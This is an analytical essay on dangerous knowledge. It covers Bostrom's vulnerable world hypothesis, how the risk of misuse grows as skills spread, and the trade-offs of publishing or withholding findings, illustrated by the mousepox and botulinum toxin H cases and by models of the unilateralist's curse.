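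Withholding information helps mainly with Type-1 dangers. It might delay a Type-2a danger by keeping a method from rival states, but they can steal the method or develop it themselves. It does little about Type-2b dangers, where the harmful technology is in everyday use. Secrecy could make Type-0 dangers worse by leaving fewer people to check the calculations.

### The arithmetic of diffusion

Type-1 dangers grow as knowledge spreads because more people become able to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a million people could each cause one, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of trying and succeeding. The chance that a particular person does not is 0.999999. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is 0.999999 raised to the power of one million, or about 37 percent. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is therefore about 63 percent.

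If N people each have a yearly chance p of causing an event, the chance of at least one event in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p fixed at one in a million, this chance changes with the number of people as follows.

| People able to act | Chance within one year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 99.995% |
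| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | Practically 100% |

When few people are able to cause a catastrophe, the yearly risk grows almost in proportion to their number. As the number rises further, the risk levels off near certainty, and restricting access reduces it less. Cutting the number from 100,000 to 10,000 lowers the yearly risk by about nine tenths, but cutting it from ten million to one million still leaves the risk at 63 percent. Controls on access therefore do the most good before a skill has spread widely.

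The weak point is p, which nobody has measured. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, but he cites no evidence for the figure, and it counts people with the motive rather than successful attacks per year. The first people to master a technique are also unlikely to be a random sample of the population. They may all work in a certain kind of laboratory, where employers can screen them. Many who try will also fail as long as the work takes tacit knowledge.

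Uncertainty about p also changes the answer. If p is equally likely to be zero for everyone or two in a million for everyone, the average is still one in a million, but the chance of a catastrophe in the first year falls to 43 percent, because there may be no danger. A year without a catastrophe would then raise the probability that p is zero from 50 to 88 percent. The 63 percent figure depends entirely on the numbers assumed, so it is best read as an illustration of how the risk grows.

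### Four responses and what they cost

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. The first is to restrict technology. Stopping all invention would itself be an existential catastrophe, because it would mean permanent stagnation. Giving up particular lines of research is more realistic, and he would discourage work on cheaper ways to enrich uranium, for example. He also favours differential technological development, which means developing protective technologies before dangerous ones.

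A second response is to change people's motives. This could help with Type-2a, where friendlier relations between a few states might be enough, but it does little about Type-1. Suppose 8,000 people would use a black ball, and the number needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from one to 8,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the group to 4,000 would prevent disaster only if more than 4,000 were needed, which has about an 8 percent chance. Bostrom's estimate is 5 or 10 percent. Removing the danger altogether might require changing human nature everywhere.

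The third response is preventive policing so effective that almost nobody could carry out a mass attack. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers watch whatever it flags. He deliberately gave the device an Orwellian name. He calculates that at about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of world output. The more serious drawback is the threat to freedom, since such a system could protect despots from rebellion and make everyone else afraid to say anything unusual.

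The fourth response is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate, since policing doesn't help when they are the source of the danger. It would deal with Type-2a and Type-2b vulnerabilities, and it could compel a country that refused to police its own citizens. But a world government would be a single point of failure. If it adopted a bad ideology, no country would be left outside it to show that another system worked better.

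Bostrom lists keeping dangerous information from spreading with narrower measures, not among the four. He calls censorship "at best a stopgap", because others may rediscover whatever the censor hides. Censorship can still be valuable if someone uses the time it gains to build a defence. Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures such as background checks in some laboratories, closer tracking of materials and equipment, and better monitoring of disease.

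### The argument from stakes

Someone who thinks the entire future is at stake will weigh the drawbacks of these responses differently. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people think the opposite. His reason was that survivors of the first war could rebuild, and history might continue for a billion years.

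Bostrom estimates that if Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, and each person lives about a century, there could be 10^16 future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. His estimates that allow for space travel and digital minds are far larger.

From this Bostrom derives a rule he calls "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", one without an existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people trying to benefit humanity as a whole, and accepts that there are other moral aims. The calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts equally whenever it is lived. Someone who rejects those assumptions might still care about avoiding existential catastrophe. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes,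 thinks people owe some loyalty to the human future as a shared project.

Maxipok is of limited help in deciding whether to publish dangerous knowledge. It implies that even a small change in risk matters a great deal because the future could be so large, but it does not determine whether publishing or withholding a result would reduce that risk. The same alarming result could help an attacker or speed up a vaccine against a civilisation-ending disease, so the enormous stakes are a reason both to withhold it and to publish it.

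### A hypothesis without a probability

The vulnerable world hypothesis concerns what will happen if technology keeps advancing and governance stays weak. Bostrom calls its truth an open question and gives no probability, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also says that it supports more surveillance and global governance roughly in proportion to how probable it is. Without a probability, nobody can tell how much surveillance it would justify. The hypothesis also gives no date beyond "at some point", and a black ball due in three centuries would call for different policies from one due next year.

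In a 2018 blog post with nearly the same title, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson similarly complained that many people in technology were warning that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs or computers. He had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms. He also worried that unlikely, extreme scenarios make a poor guide to policy, just as lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law".

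One reply is that past harms are weak evidence about the harm a sudden discovery could do. In the easy-nukes story, statistics on bombings would have looked normal until the day Szilard had his idea. Bostrom also argued in 2002 that our survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be left to record a case in which everyone died. Both points are fair, but they make the hypothesis hard to test, which gives its supporters reason to be cautious too.

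Bostrom's other reply is that governments could run out of time if they wait until a particular danger is in view. The warning could be as short as hours or days, and a surveillance system takes years to build. Cooperation between countries takes even longer. Even though everyone accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. In a footnote, he mentions a more encouraging case, the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

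### Surveillance as a danger in itself

One objection to Bostrom's remedies is that they could lead to outcomes on his own 2002 list of existential risks, which includes a misguided world government that uses advanced surveillance to make itself permanent and a repressive global regime that wastes most of humanity's potential. Surveillance might also create some of the enemies it was meant to stop by radicalising people who resent it. The LessWrong essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* concludes that empowering a global government would probably increase existential risk overall.

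*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) shows that the remedy could do net harm even without a tyranny. MacAskill and Assadi imagine that a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 percent to zero, but would also make the future 5 percent less valuable by reducing diversity and locking in more authoritarian control. If surviving without that government is worth 100 and extinction is worth nothing, refusing the government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has one of 95. Someone who followed maxipok would accept it anyway, since a loss of 5 percent isn't an existential catastrophe. Given that loss, the government is worth having only if it removes an extinction risk of more than 5 percent.

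Maxipok would be a safer guide if nearly all possible futures were either very good or almost worthless. Bostrom has suggested that this may be roughly true, because civilisations that are good enough might gradually approach the best course. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this, because a lasting dictator might learn what is right and not care, and groups with different values might divide up the resources of space, which would leave a future somewhere in between.

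Bostrom acknowledges that his paper leaves out most of the case against surveillance and does not settle whether it would be desirable overall. In its defence, he argues that the hypothesis supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns. He adds that a government could build the system and leave it mostly unused, or require several independent bodies to approve each search, and that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic after an attack. The last argument is the most persuasive, since frightened governments do seize new powers, but it assumes that the project would remain careful. Bostrom also quotes a warning that a surveillance system, once built, would be hard to dismantle and dangerous in the wrong hands.

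### Whether defence can keep up

The hypothesis already partly accounts for the objection that defences will also improve. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing, and one closes when people gain the means to stop the technology from doing unacceptable damage. For example, better air filters and faster detection of outbreaks could turn a biological technology that threatens civilisation into a less serious danger.

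If a million people are able to carry out an attack, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds that year is 63 percent. A defence that defeats nine attacks in ten cuts each person's chance to one in ten million and the overall risk to 9.5 percent. If the number of people able to act then grows to ten million, the risk returns to 63 percent. Such a defence can therefore offset only one tenfold increase in the number of people able to act.

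Bostrom replies that nothing guarantees defence will keep pace. In 2002 he judged that a destructive nanomachine would be considerably easier to build than a worldwide defence against it, and he suspects there may never be adequate protection against nuclear explosions. Neither example shows that attackers have the advantage in general. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers, whereas a new vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time.

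## Deciding whether to publish

Publishing a dangerous finding can help both the people who might misuse it and the people who could defend against them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2019) sets out the factors that determine which side gains more. It focuses on AI research, but the same factors matter in other fields. How much attackers gain depends mainly on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can absorb and apply it. For defenders, it also matters whether an adequate defence is possible and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

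### What attackers gain

A paper adds nothing for an attacker who already knows the result, and very little for one who can't understand it. The risk comes mainly from readers who are skilled enough to use the finding but not to make it themselves, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone."

Lewis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about biology. Researchers can share an easy discovery widely if the only likely misusers are a few sophisticated groups, because those groups probably have it already or soon will. But publicising even an easy discovery is risky if many unskilled people are likely to misuse it, since many of them would never have discovered it on their own.

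Some invented numbers show how these factors combine. Suppose 1,060 groups would misuse a finding if they could.

| Skill | Groups | Would know anyway | Could apply it | Capable if unpublished | Capable if published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 90% | 80% | 7.2 | 8 |
| Moderate | 50 | 10% | 20% | 1 | 10 |
| Low | 1,000 | 0% | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1,060 | | | 8.2 | 19 |

Publication more than doubles the number of capable groups, and nearly all the added groups are moderately skilled. Unskilled groups are by far the most numerous, but only one of them becomes capable. If the technique became easy enough for one unskilled group in a hundred to apply, that number would rise to ten.

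Most attacks also require several pieces of knowledge. Lewis and colleagues compare them to a puzzle, in which each piece is less hazardous when more of the others are missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of finding each missing piece. With three missing, the chance of finding them all is one in a thousand, and publishing one raises it to one in a hundred. With only one missing, publishing it raises the chance from one in ten to certainty. The hardest piece to find may be a broadly useful invention, or the tacit knowledge needed to make a technique work, rather than an experimental result.

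Information can also substitute for something an attacker lacks. A group with plenty of money and no skilled staff gains little from learning of another expensive method, but a lot from learning of one that needs less skill.

Shevlane and Dafoe think that researchers deciding whether to publish a finding should disregard the chance that another laboratory will soon publish it. If two laboratories each used the other as an excuse, both would publish a finding that they could have kept secret together. The chance that attackers will discover the finding themselves does count, because no agreement among scientists would prevent that.

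### What defenders gain

In the example above, suppose every capable group is equally likely to attack. If publication leads to a defence that stops 57 percent of attacks, publishing and not publishing do equal harm, because 43 percent of 19 is about 8.2. With a weaker defence, publishing does more harm.

If the defence will eventually stop nine attacks in ten, how soon it is ready also matters. If the finding stays secret, 8.2 capable groups over ten years make 82 "group-years" of danger. If authors publish it and the defence is ready after two years, the total is 19 × 2 for the unprotected years plus 1.9 × 8 for the rest, or about 53. If the defence takes five years, the total is about 105, which is worse than secrecy. Publication and secrecy are equally dangerous when the defence takes about three years and eight months.

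This is why lessons from software may not apply elsewhere. Disclosing a software flaw often favours defenders, because repairs are usually quick to make and distribute. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers had borrowed conclusions from the debate over software disclosure without checking whether their own field was similar. Defences in biology are usually much slower. Sometimes no adequate defence may exist, in which case publication does little more than warn defenders.

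The comparison assumes that defenders learn of the danger only through publication. If the discoverers can warn them privately, defenders can start work while fewer attackers learn of the danger than if it were published. But the discoverers may not know who could help, so they might fail to warn the laboratory that would have developed the best defence.

### What a delay is worth

How long withholding a result delays its spread depends on how soon someone else finds it. If ten outside groups each have a 5 percent yearly rate of finding it, their combined rate is 0.5 discoveries a year, so the first discovery comes after 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 years on average. If better tools or a useful hint made every group ten times faster, the average would fall to about ten weeks.

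Many secrets would last much less time than the average. If the groups work independently at constant rates, the chance that none of them finds the result within t years is e^(−0.5t), so there is an even chance that at least one will find it within about 17 months. For someone building a defence, the useful figure is the chance that the secret lasts until the defence is ready.

| Time the defence needs | Chance the secret lasts, average wait of two years | Chance the secret lasts, average wait of ten weeks |
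|---|---|---|
| One month | 96% | 66% |
| One year | 61% | Under 1% |
| Five years | 8% | Practically none |

Withholding information about a vulnerability is most likely to succeed when the vulnerability can be fixed quickly. It can still be worthwhile if the information gets out before a defence is ready, because fewer people are able to attack while it stays secret. But a later release may also be more dangerous. Lewis and colleagues note that information becomes more hazardous if it relies on a technique that is about to get much cheaper, so authors should consider who could use it in several years as well as who could use it now.

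Nobody knows the rates that the calculation depends on. The groups are also unlikely to be independent, because they read the same journals and one advance might speed them all up. Announcing that a paper omits something dangerous could speed them up too, by showing them where to look. The two years are the average wait for the next discovery, but a second discoverer may also decide to keep quiet, so the wait for someone to publish or misuse the result could be longer.

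### Mousepox

In 1998 two Australian scientists, Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw, accidentally made mousepox much deadlier. Mousepox doesn't harm people but is related to smallpox. The scientists wanted a contagious virus that would make mice infertile, because each of Australia's periodic mouse plagues costs the grain industry about $75 million. According to The Atlantic's *Designer Bugs* (2002), a genetic change meant to improve the contraceptive effect produced a virus that killed all ten mice in the first trial, though they belonged to a strain that normally survives mousepox. By November the researchers knew that it also killed 60 percent of vaccinated mice. Accounts differ on the death rates, but they agree that vaccination did not reliably protect the mice.

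The experiment raised the worry that a similar change might let smallpox defeat its vaccine. Smallpox killed more people in the twentieth century than all the century's wars, and mass vaccination would be the main defence if anyone released it. Nobody had reviewed the experiment with this risk in mind. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research* describes how two committees approved the proposal. The researchers had mentioned that the virus might kill the mice, but thought this unlikely, and neither committee raised any concern beyond routine containment.

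Jackson and Ramshaw didn't submit their paper until July 2000. Before publishing they consulted colleagues and two smallpox experts, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, who saw no reason to suppress the results. The head of their research organisation asked the Australian government, which had no objection because the work did not violate the treaty banning biological weapons. Compliance with the treaty was a weak test, because the treaty allows peaceful research, which can still produce results that are dangerous to publish. The journal's reviewers raised no concerns about misuse, and the paper appeared in February 2001.

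Supporters of publication argued that attackers would learn little from it. The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a report by an American expert committee, found that the techniques were already in many papers and that earlier studies had pointed towards the result. Publishing was also a way to warn other scientists. The Australian government was particularly concerned that another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous it could be. Jackson said in Hayadan's *Fear* that the authors wanted the public and other researchers to know that technology with this potential existed.

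Critics called the paper a road map for terrorists and thought the journal should have rejected it, or at least removed the methods. Another group at the same institution argued that the result was predictable and that Jackson and Ramshaw shouldn't have attempted the experiment at all.

If the result was predictable, the paper revealed little, but the experiment was also less necessary. Jackson and Ramshaw knew the field well but had thought a lethal virus unlikely, and the National Academies committee called the deaths of vaccinated mice "somewhat surprising". An attacker could easily have failed to predict the result too. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) makes a similar point about the laboratory synthesis of horsepox, another relative of smallpox. Experts already knew it was possible, but most people would not have made the connection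 until news articles explained it.

Removing the methods would probably have achieved little, because they were available elsewhere. The new and worrying part was the general idea that a modified virus could overcome vaccination, and warning anyone about that would have meant revealing it.

The press spread the idea much further than the journal did. Ramshaw mentioned the forthcoming paper in a New Scientist interview on another subject, and the magazine prepared a story to coincide with publication. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Jackson thought the story sensationalised the work. Coverage revived after someone sent anthrax through the American mail that October.

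Defenders did use the warning. The biophysicist Steven Block, who had led a study of such threats for the US government, told The Atlantic that the researchers had "done us a service" because people needed a real example before they would act. Broad (2003), in *Bioterror Researchers Build a More Lethal Mousepox*, reports that American scientists deliberately made a deadlier version to test treatments. The best combinations of vaccine and drugs protected mice, and the scientists thought these combinations would probably protect people from a similar form of smallpox. The Los Angeles Times' *Creation of a Deadly Virus Sets Off Furor* reports that Mark Buller, one of the American scientists, received hate mail for the work.

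This result came nearly three years after publication, and about five years after Jackson first saw vaccinated mice die. A private warning to biodefence laboratories in 1998 might have produced it sooner without making the finding public. The smallpox virus was also hard to obtain, since only two laboratories officially held it, so most readers lacked something else they would have needed for an attack. The lack of any known attack therefore doesn't show that publishing was safe. Lewis and colleagues consider the finding a large part of what an attacker would need, and argue that because the worst case could threaten civilisation, the reasons for disclosing it had to be stronger. A private warning would have come closer to meeting that standard.

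### Botulinum toxin H

Twelve years later, in 2013, researchers at California's public health department announced a new type of botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence, in case someone used it to make the toxin before an antitoxin existed. Botulinum toxins are bacterial poisons that cause paralysis. Scientists already knew of seven types, the last found in 1970, and had antitoxins for all of them. The eighth, type H, came from a sick infant, and the available antitoxins did not appear to stop it.

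The Journal of Infectious Diseases made a very unusual exception to its rule that authors must put sequences in a public database. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research of concern*, knew of no earlier life sciences paper that had been redacted for security reasons.

It is less clear who decided to publish without the sequence. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* quotes the journal's editorial, which said that the authors had consulted several federal agencies and "received approval" to do so. Korch (2014), an official at the US health department, disagreed in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, writing that the government had not seen the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them and had not recommended withholding anything. Readers of the editorial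 could have believed that the government had weighed the danger when it had only talked to the authors.

Some scientists thought the researchers should have waited to publish. Ron Fouchier, whose own influenza research had caused a publication dispute, asked why they hadn't waited for an antitoxin. A deputy editor told Branswell, writing in Scientific American, that the discovery was important enough for scientists to know about. Other scientists wanted more information. In *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, Johnson (2014) objected to the missing data and called the toxin a "purported" new type.

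The doubts proved justified. CIDRAP reports that in June 2015 scientists from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Wisconsin showed that existing antitoxins completely blocked the toxin in mice and in cultured cells. The toxin's structure was a hybrid of two known types. Government scientists had published the sequence in December 2014 because they knew of the CDC's early results and considered the toxin less dangerous than it had seemed.

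The correction appeared twenty months after the original announcement. Paul Keim, a geneticist and former chair of the US government's biosecurity advisory board, thought secrecy had made this work harder. The authors could have shared the sequence confidentially, but instead other scientists had to determine it again. Lewis and colleagues likewise conclude that restricting access limited how many groups could study the toxin or work on a treatment.

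Nobody has measured how much of the delay came from withholding the sequence, but the delay in sharing the bacterium may have mattered more. The CDC's Susan Maslanka guessed that the Californians had used an older, weaker antitoxin. If so, the quickest way to find the mistake was to test the toxin again with a better antitoxin, and other laboratories needed the bacterium more than the sequence to do that. Vetted researchers did eventually receive the bacterium, but Keim thought they could have had it sooner, perhaps even before the first papers came out.

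The original alarm was exaggerated but not baseless. A later review, *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, notes that existing antitoxins neutralise this toxin much less efficiently than they do the standard types. Keim also praised the decision to publish a warning without the details a wrongdoer would need, but he complained that the people who could check the claim didn't get those details either. He suggested giving sensitive data to a neutral third party, which would share it with qualified researchers, or setting a deadline for the authors to release it.

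The worst case was also much less serious than with mousepox. Lewis and colleagues describe it as a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe, because even past state programmes struggled to spread such toxins widely. They think the benefits of at least limited disclosure may have outweighed the risks.

### Who has to prove what

In both cases, the people deciding could not show whether publication would do more good than harm. The precautionary principle is a rule for such decisions. Under its milder form, which governments adopted for environmental policy in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The stronger form shifts the burden of proof, so anyone who wants to do something that might cause grave harm must show that it is acceptably safe.

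Science normally puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a result. Under the stronger principle, Jackson and Ramshaw would have had to show that their paper wouldn't help an attacker. They could hardly have shown this, and their critics could not show that it would help one, so the decision would have gone against whichever side bore the burden of proof.

One reason Lewis and colleagues give for leaning towards caution is that underestimating a hazard usually has worse consequences than overestimating it. Suppose a reviewer's best guess is that a paper will cause 100 deaths, but the true figure is equally likely to be ten times lower or ten times higher. The average of 10 and 1,000 is 505, so a reviewer who considered only the best guess would underestimate the expected number of deaths by a factor of about five.

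The same arithmetic applies to the benefits. If the best guess is that the paper will save 100 lives, and that guess is just as uncertain, the expected number of lives saved is also 505. Uncertainty favours withholding only if the harm is more uncertain than the benefit, or could be much larger. That may be true of a finding that would help someone start a pandemic, but it is less plausible for one about a toxin that is hard to spread.

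Withholding information can also cause grave harm. If existing antitoxins had failed against type H, patients could have died because too few researchers were able to work on a new one. No one could have proved that secrecy was safe either, so the stronger principle, applied consistently, can forbid both publishing and withholding. The National Academies committee warned against prohibiting risky experiments without thoroughly assessing their benefits as well as their dangers.

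Defenders of the principle can reply that wrongly withholding a result is usually easier to reverse than wrongly publishing it. This is a good argument for waiting while someone investigates, but not for waiting indefinitely, since a later release won't bring back people who died in the meantime. Keim's release date fits this reasoning. Authors could withhold a worrying result for a fixed period while vetted laboratories test it. After that, anyone who wanted to keep it secret for longer would have to justify doing so.

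## Why groups release too much: the unilateralist's curse

Often several colleagues or laboratories know of the same finding and separately weigh the benefits and dangers of publishing it. The finding becomes public as soon as one of them releases it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, argue that such groups will release too much even if every member cares only about the common good and nobody is biased towards publishing. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

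In their first example, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Publishing could help people build defences, or help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

Their real cases are less clear-cut. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. In another case, a magazine called The Progressive published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in 1979. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to judge either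 decision. Their clearest example of failure is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia, which didn't involve secrets. Many people could have introduced them, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, with disastrous results for farmland.

Gregory Lewis (2018) asked in *Horsepox synthesis* whether the laboratory synthesis of horsepox was a case of the curse. It was one if other teams had held back because of the danger, but that is hard to establish because people rarely announce the experiments they decide not to do.

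### The model

Suppose N people can each publish a finding. Publication has a true value V*, which is positive if it would do more good than harm and negative if the reverse. Nobody knows V*, so each person forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative.

Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. If V* is negative, a person correctly stays silent as long as their error is smaller than −V*, since only a larger error would lift the estimate above zero. One person therefore stays silent with probability F(−V*), and all N do so with probability F(−V*)^N. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

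P = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

The table assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1, so a value of −1 means the harm is about as large as a typical error.

| People able to publish | Chance of release if V* = −1 | Chance of release if V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 100 | Practically 100% | 90% |

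Only about one person in 44 would misjudge a finding with a value of −2, but if a hundred people have the finding, at least one of them will probably misjudge it.

The group hardly ever makes the opposite mistake of withholding a good finding. If V* is +1 and five people can publish, the finding stays secret only if all five are too pessimistic, and the probability of that is about one in 10,000. As the group grows, it becomes less likely to withhold a good finding and more likely to release a bad one.

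Whether a secret gets out depends on the highest estimate in the group rather than the average, and the highest estimate becomes less accurate as the group grows. With the errors assumed here, the highest of five estimates is 1.16 too high on average, and the highest of ten is 1.54 too high. Groups can still be wiser than individuals when their members' judgements are combined. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, implies that the combined judgement of many independent and reasonably competent people tends to be right.

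### The winner's curse

Economists know the same problem from auctions. If bidders independently estimate an oil field's value and each bids their estimate, the winner is whoever overestimated most, and probably pays too much. A sensible bidder therefore bids less than their own estimate.

People often fail to make this allowance. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares several theories with experiments that Holt and Sherman published in 1994, in which buyers made offers to a seller. In the version designed to produce a winner's curse, buyers offered 3.78 on average, while a fully rational buyer would have offered about 3. In a version without the curse, they offered an average of 2.03, almost exactly the rational amount. They offered too much only when they had to consider what winning would reveal about the value.

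An overpaying bidder at least bears the loss and may learn from it. The cost of a mistaken publication falls mostly on other people.

### When one person can block

The curse also works in reverse. If five people must all agree before something happens, the most pessimistic of them decides. With V* at +1 and the same errors as before, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one of the five blocks a good initiative. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the Norse god Baldr. The goddess of the underworld promised to release him if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council can also block its resolutions, though these vetoes partly reflect national interests rather than honest disagreement about the common good.

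Giving every co-author or reviewer a veto over a dangerous paper would therefore lead the group to withhold too much instead of publishing too much.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that covers both cases. Under this principle, people acting for the common good who could each take or block a step alone should become less likely to do so. They should hold back just enough that, if everyone followed the principle, the group could expect to act neither too often nor too rarely. They can do this in three ways.

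The first is to talk. If people disagree because they have seen different evidence, they can pool it and act on their best joint estimate. But talking takes time, they may not know who the others are, and they may still disagree after sharing all their evidence. The economist Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start from the same beliefs and have common knowledge of one another's conclusions can't disagree, but real people seldom meet those conditions.

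The second is for each person to allow for the curse privately, as a careful bidder does. One person's choice to publish makes a difference only if everyone else stays silent. Each person should therefore ask how good publication would be if everyone else had judged it harmful, and publish only if it still looks worthwhile. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious this should make people when V* follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone should publish if their estimate is above zero. With two people, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could do this calculation, since it requires guessing how many others could act and how wrong they might be.

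The third is to defer to a group or institution when acting, while keeping one's own opinion. Their slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule that gives the decision to one person or body would work, even letting the tallest person decide, though nobody would accept that rule. More realistically, people can obey existing laws and customs, such as journals' procedures for screening risky papers, or hold a majority vote. If they can't communicate, each can choose to publish only if they think a majority would favour it. This works less well when people overestimate how many others agree with them.

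The table compares these methods for five people, using the same errors as before. The cautious threshold for five is about 1.13.

| How the five decide | Chance of releasing a finding worth −1 | Chance of withholding a finding worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | 58% | 0.01% |
| One person decides for everyone | 16% | 16% |
| Each uses the cautious threshold | 8% | 5% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
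| They average their estimates | 1% | 1% |

Deference also has problems. If scientists follow national law, the decision passes to governments, and the most permissive one may release what the others would have kept secret. If they vote instead, it is unclear who should take part. Counting only those able to act excludes anyone who thought the work too dangerous to begin, which biases the vote towards enthusiasts. It also excludes the people the decision will affect.

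### When asking for advice spreads the hazard

Two of these remedies usually involve talking to other people, which can cause the harm they are meant to prevent when the information is hazardous. Someone who describes a dangerous finding to ten colleagues to get their opinion has released it to ten people, each of whom can now publish it. If five people know of a finding worth −1 and consult another five, and all ten then act on their own judgement, the chance of release rises from 58 to 82 percent. Consultation reduces the risk only if the people consulted agree in advance to accept the group's decision, or at least to keep the secret.

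*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, suggests a partial way round this. The few experts who know a secret can ask whether most outsiders, if they knew it too, would want it released to a world that still didn't. This doesn't spread the secret, but the experts have to guess the answer, and an expert who is too optimistic about the finding may also be too optimistic about what other people would think of it.

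A small, trusted body that several laboratories can consult confidentially seems a better compromise. A few more people learn the secret, but the decision no longer belongs to whoever most wants to publish. Members could also advise on the general kind of danger before hearing any details.

### Would rational people fall for it?

The curse arises because people act on their first impression, which a fully rational person would not do. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, makes this point using Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1998 analysis of juries. Suppose a publication is equally likely to be good or bad, both kinds of mistake are equally serious, and each of three scientists has an independent impression that is right 75 percent of the time. If one scientist has a favourable impression and the other two follow their own, the first scientist's choice matters only when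 both of the others have unfavourable impressions. With two impressions against one, publication has only a 25 percent chance of being good, so the first scientist should stay silent.

But if everyone reasons this way, everyone stays silent whatever their impression, and no one can infer anything from the others' silence. Each scientist then has reason to trust a favourable impression again. The reasoning is consistent only if scientists with favourable impressions publish at random, some of the time. In a group of 15, each scientist with a favourable impression should publish with a probability of about 15 percent.

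With these numbers, the group still releases a harmful finding 43 percent of the time and withholds a good one 18 percent of the time, an average error rate of about 30 percent. It would do worse by following first impressions, releasing a harmful finding 99 percent of the time. But a majority vote would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time, and even a single scientist deciding for everyone would be wrong only 25 percent of the time.

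*Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) anticipated this last result. It proved that when identical people can't communicate, the best strategy they can all share is stable, because nobody can improve the outcome by changing their own behaviour alone. Armstrong added that giving people different roles could plausibly do better. His proof also implies that if 14 of the scientists keep to the 15 percent rule, the last can publish on every favourable impression without making the expected outcome any worse. This is true of each scientist, but if all 15 acted on it, the curse would return in full.

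### What people do in experiments

People seem to fall between the naive and the rational models. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges. Participants often chose to impose an event on everyone when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which sometimes stopped them from imposing events that looked desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so they acted too often.

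The fear of blame did reduce the excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. A dangerous discovery known to two or three laboratories fits that description, so the curse may be weaker there than the formula predicts. However, these results come from hypothetical scenarios and games, and a scientist with a real discovery also stands to gain a publication.

Other experiments show that people can consider when their choice matters. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* tested groups of three and six. When conviction required a unanimous vote, many participants voted to convict even though their own evidence pointed to innocence. This makes sense because one vote to acquit blocks a conviction, so a person's vote changes the verdict only if everyone else votes to convict. The theory predicted individual votes better than it predicted the groups' verdicts.

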